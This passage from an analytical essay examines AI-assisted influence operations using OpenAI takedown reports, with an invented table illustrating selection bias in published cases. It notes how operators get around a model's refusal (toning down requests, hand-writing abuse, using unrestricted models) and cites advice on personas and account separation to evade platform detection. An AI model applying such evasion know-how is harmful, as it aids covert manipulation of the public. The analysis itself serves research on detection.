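Operators know that accounts are harder to disguise than text. One of the reports that the Chinese operators uploaded, about Facebook, recommended building trustworthy personas with everyday content, keeping backup accounts and separating the accounts' activity so that the platform would not notice the coordination. This sounds like the camouflage that the Internet Research Agency used before 2016. Operators don't always follow such advice, and the accounts in the Tech and Tariffs campaign were new and had almost no friends. Other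 operators take over accounts that already have a history. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy report that Spamouflage, a large pro-China operation, probably uses some hijacked accounts.

A model's refusals can also change the tone of what operators publish. When the Chinese operators asked for comments insulting the dissident Li Ying, ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks. An operator who wants abuse must tone down the request, write the abuse by hand or use a model without such limits, as CopyCop's operators apparently did. The AI-written posts that OpenAI can study are therefore likely to be milder than those from operations that use other models.

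Scams are the only field where OpenAI treats emotion as a separate stage. Its February 2026 report divides a scam into the "ping", which makes contact, the "zing", which arouses emotion, and the "sting", which takes the money. Even the zing can be calm in tone, as when fraudsters posing as lawyers tried to win their victims' trust by sounding professional.

### A trend, or a change in what gets caught

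Three of the operations that OpenAI exposed between August and October 2026 used respectable fronts, posing as a research centre, a think tank and seven freelance journalists. These cases don't establish that operators are abandoning outrage, but there are reasons to expect some movement in that direction. AI now writes English that editors will accept, and OpenAI's review suggests that articles in real outlets spread further than posts from fake accounts.

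Takedown reports cover only operations that someone noticed and chose to publicize, so the mix of published cases can change even when the operators don't. Suppose 50 angry operations and 50 sober ones are running the whole time. At first, investigators rely on public posts, where angry accounts attract more complaints. Later, model companies start reading prompts, which expose sober operations as easily as angry ones. The reports would then include a larger share of sober operations.

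| Invented example | Angry operations exposed | Sober operations exposed | Sober share of published cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators rely on public posts | 20 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 20% |
| Model companies also investigate prompts | 20 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 43% |

The sober share more than doubles although no operator has changed anything. The real cases fit this explanation fairly well. OpenAI, which can see prompts, exposed all three respectable fronts, while Graphika, which works from public material, exposed the accounts that posted angrily about a Grinch. But these few cases can't prove the explanation, and OpenAI also exposed the complaints about electricity bills.

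False fronts are also older than language models. NPR notes that OpenAI compared the Social Research Center with a 2020 Russian operation, linked to the Internet Research Agency, that posed as an independent news outlet. OpenAI said that both October operations closely resembled complex operations from before AI. Operators who used sober fronts also spread emotional material. Dark Clark's operators ran a research centre and spread a false alarm about La Paz's water, and the Burke Institute's promoters also wrote for a channel that attacked the German government. The published cases are better evidence that operators use different tones for different purposes than that they are giving up emotion.

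Companies could help answer this question by publishing complete archives, as Twitter once did. OpenAI's reports contain only screenshots and quotations chosen to illustrate a case. If the company released all the public posts it had matched to each operation, researchers could score their emotional language against that of ordinary posts from the same discussions and track the difference from year to year. This data would still leave out operators who run their own models, who may have the most freedom to generate angry posts.
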